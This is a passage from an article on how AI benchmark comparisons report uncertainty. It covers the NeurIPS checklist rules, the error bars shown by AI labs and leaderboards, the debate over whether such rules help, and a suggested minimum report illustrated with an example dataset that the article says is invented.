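Authors can ignore much of this and still have their paper accepted. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its Evaluations and Datasets track that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Reviewers must still assess the statistical soundness of papers that propose evaluation methods. For new benchmarks, they consider whether another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper's description.

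This flexibility is partly justified, because a paper that proves a theorem may need no error bars, and a rigid rule would encourage authors to add meaningless ones. De Wynter similarly recommends that reviewers' checklists cover statistical tests without requiring them. But authors have little other incentive to include tests. Among the most-cited papers claiming state-of-the-art results, de Wynter found no significant difference in citations between those with statistical tests and those without.

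### What laboratories and leaderboards disclose

AI companies and independent evaluators publish many comparisons outside conferences, so the NeurIPS rules don't apply to them. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* collects examples of how they show uncertainty. Many report only averages, and those that add error bars usually extend them one standard error either side of the score. Google DeepMind did this for a system in which several AI agents work on mathematics. Epoch AI also uses standard errors, but labels them in only two views of its interactive charts. Scale AI's full leaderboard describes its error bars only as a "range".

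The only clear example of 95% confidence intervals in the collection comes from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Its charts label the intervals, but the bars are faint and easy to miss. The collection contains only examples that one researcher came across, so it doesn't show how common each practice is.

The type of error bar matters because readers tend to compare bars by eye. When equally wide error bars for two independent scores just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006 (strong evidence of a difference) if the bars are 95% confidence intervals, but about 0.16 (very weak evidence) if they are standard errors.

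One suggestion is to draw the 95% interval in a solid colour and fade the colour out towards the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals. Correll and Gleicher (2014) studied similar charts and found that readers drew more accurate conclusions from gradual fading than from ordinary error bars. Fading discourages readers from treating the ends of the bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values.

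Labeling an interval or improving the chart does not show which kind of variation the interval includes. Anthropic describes its bootstrap as sampling "within problems", which suggests that it resampled the attempts at each problem but kept the same problems. If so, the error bars include variation between runs but not variation from the choice of problems.

Run counts are useful only with this information. Epoch AI's 8 to 16 runs per model make run noise fairly small on many benchmarks, but a narrow error bar on one of its charts could still leave out item noise.

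### Do rules about error bars help?

Recht (2025), a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks science should have very few mandates and supports only one, which is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. On this view, the NeurIPS rules about error bars are a ritual that makes papers look rigorous without improving them.

The argument is most persuasive for small sets of hard problems. A single AIME exam has 15 problems, so anyone can read all the answers to see what a model can do with them. If it solves even one problem that no earlier model could solve, that is interesting whatever its average score. LLM answers vary by design, and a standard error doesn't explain why a model succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. Researchers also came up with many of the field's most useful ideas, such as the attention mechanism and the Adam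 optimizer, by following their intuition rather than testing for significance. Drug regulators need statistical rules because they must decide which drugs to approve, but nobody has shown that such rules improve the tens of thousands of papers submitted to NeurIPS. The NeurIPS checklist also includes guidance on normal approximations, even though the conference doesn't generally require authors to release their code.

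Much of this is right. A claim that a model can solve a particular problem needs a careful check of the solution, not a confidence interval. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a correct one is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, though the model may have seen the problem in training. Researchers who read the answers can also find faults that repeated runs would not reveal, such as the grading rule that required the wrong total for a set of flights.

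Reading models' answers can add a lot to a statistical comparison, as Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues show. They checked all of the roughly 10,000 answers in their study by hand. Their statistical analysis couldn't separate the two best models, Grok-4 and o3-mini, but the answers suggested different strengths. Grok-4 tended to work through long standard procedures, while o3-mini did better on eight problems that involved visualising shapes. Both models failed 13 problems in every condition, and about half of those required calculating an area. A developer could do more with these observations than with the statistical result.

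But the researchers noticed these patterns after seeing the results, and some could be due to chance. Reading answers is a good way to form an explanation for a gap, but it can't show whether the gap is real. That would require testing the models on new geometry problems and comparing the gap with the noise.

The objection fails for claims that one method beats another by a few points. Suppose two equally good methods take a test of 30 problems. Each has an even chance of solving ten of the problems, and both always get the same result on the other 20. If each method runs once, their scores will differ by at least two problems about half the time, and by at least three problems, or 10 points, about a quarter of the time. When one method solves three more problems, a careful reader of the answers could probably find a plausible reason for each, even though the gap is due to chance.

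The two attempts at the Django task described earlier are a real example. Both came from the same model with the same settings, but someone who believed that two different methods had produced them could easily have concluded that the successful method explores code more thoroughly.

People trust attention and Adam because they kept working for thousands of other researchers on different problems, even if they began as intuitions. No single paper could test a method that many times. A new method with a reported gain of 2 points has no such record, and its developers' own runs may be the only evidence available.

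The objection to the checklist itself is harder to answer, because there is little evidence on whether such rules improve research. De Wynter found a 40% increase in papers with a limitations section from 2021 to 2022, and attributes it to a new requirement at the ACL conferences on language processing. A requirement can apparently make authors add a section, but De Wynter didn't assess the quality of those sections. The long statistical guidance at NeurIPS could similarly lead authors to label their error bars better while still measuring baselines badly.

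Recht's preferred remedy, publishing every answer from every run, would help with both problems because others could read the answers and calculate whatever interval they need. NeurIPS now requires authors in its Evaluations and Datasets track to release code when their main contribution is software for others to run, such as an evaluation toolkit. Analytical papers may omit code if the authors justify doing so, but reviewers may reject a paper if they can't assess its claims without the code.

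### A minimum report

A short report can cover the main ways a comparison goes wrong. Each row in this table lists something the authors know but a reader usually can't work out.

| What to report | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| What the team repeated: sampling answers, training, or both | Whether the result applies to one trained model or to the training recipe |
| The number of runs and the score of each one | How much scores vary, and whether the average hides a failed run |
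| The difference in points, with an interval | How large or small the gain could plausibly be |
| The variation that the interval includes | Whether the claim extends to new items |
| How many variants the team tried, and which items it used to choose between them | How much of the gain may come from picking a lucky variant |
| How the team tuned, ran and graded the baseline | Whether the baseline's score is too low |
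| For any d, its formula, its denominator and the unit of observation | Whether it is comparable with a d from another paper |

For the invented data set, the report might read as follows. The details about prompts and tuning are made up too.

> Methods A and B are two prompts for the same model. We ran each prompt five times on all 100 test items at temperature 0.7, with a new sampling seed each time and no retraining. Prompt A scored 70, 72, 69, 71 and 73% (mean 71.0, SD 1.58). Prompt B scored 73, 75, 72, 76 and 74% (mean 74.0, SD 1.58). B's lead is 3.0 points. Its 95% interval is 0.7 to 5.3 points for these 100 items, counting only variation between runs. For new items of the same kind, the interval is −0.3 to 6.3 points, from a comparison paired by item that counts variation between runs and between items. We wrote eight versions of each prompt and chose the best version of each on 200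 separate items, using the same settings and grader for A and B. The run-level effect size is $d_s=1.90$, which is the lead divided by the pooled SD of whole-run scores (1.58 points). We have published the prompts, the code and every answer.

The interval for new items uses the correlation of 0.95 assumed earlier, but a real team would calculate the interval from the differences on individual items. Reporting the effect size is optional, since readers can calculate it by dividing 3.0 by 1.58.

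Listing each run's score takes hardly any more space than printing a mean with an error bar, and it removes the ambiguity of "±". It is especially useful when a method occasionally fails, because a mean and an SD don't show that four runs succeeded and one failed.

What researchers should vary between runs depends on their claim. Bethard considers it risky to compare training methods by changing only the seed, because other settings, such as the learning rate, can also affect which method wins. Changing only the seed is enough for someone who plans to use a published recipe unchanged. Researchers who claim that one kind of method is better than another however people tune it should also vary the tuning and include that variation in their report.

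The claim that an interval applies to "new items of the same kind" also needs support, because it depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the items. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 39% relied at least partly on items that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, whose problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple because calculators aren't allowed. An interval calculated from AIME scores would not show how a model handles problems with larger numbers.

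A few unusual items can change whether a result is statistically significant. Using 50 prompts, Garces Arias and colleagues found that human writing could still compete with five ways of generating text from an LLM. The result was significant, but according to their sensitivity analysis, it would not be if more than one prompt came from a different population from the rest. Few benchmark papers include a check like this, but authors can at least describe where their items came from.

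A team that can train only one model per method can still follow the same pattern. It can test each model several times, report an interval for the difference between those two models, and state that the interval excludes variation from retraining. This caveat is important because that variation can be large, as it was with the Greek-reasoning models.

A company that tests a new model on dozens of benchmarks could put one note under the results table that gives the number of runs, the type of interval and the variation it includes, and lists any benchmarks where these differ. It could provide the individual run scores and answers in a downloadable file. If publishing the questions would spoil the test for future models, the company could still number the questions and release a table of which ones the model got right or wrong, which is all a paired comparison requires.
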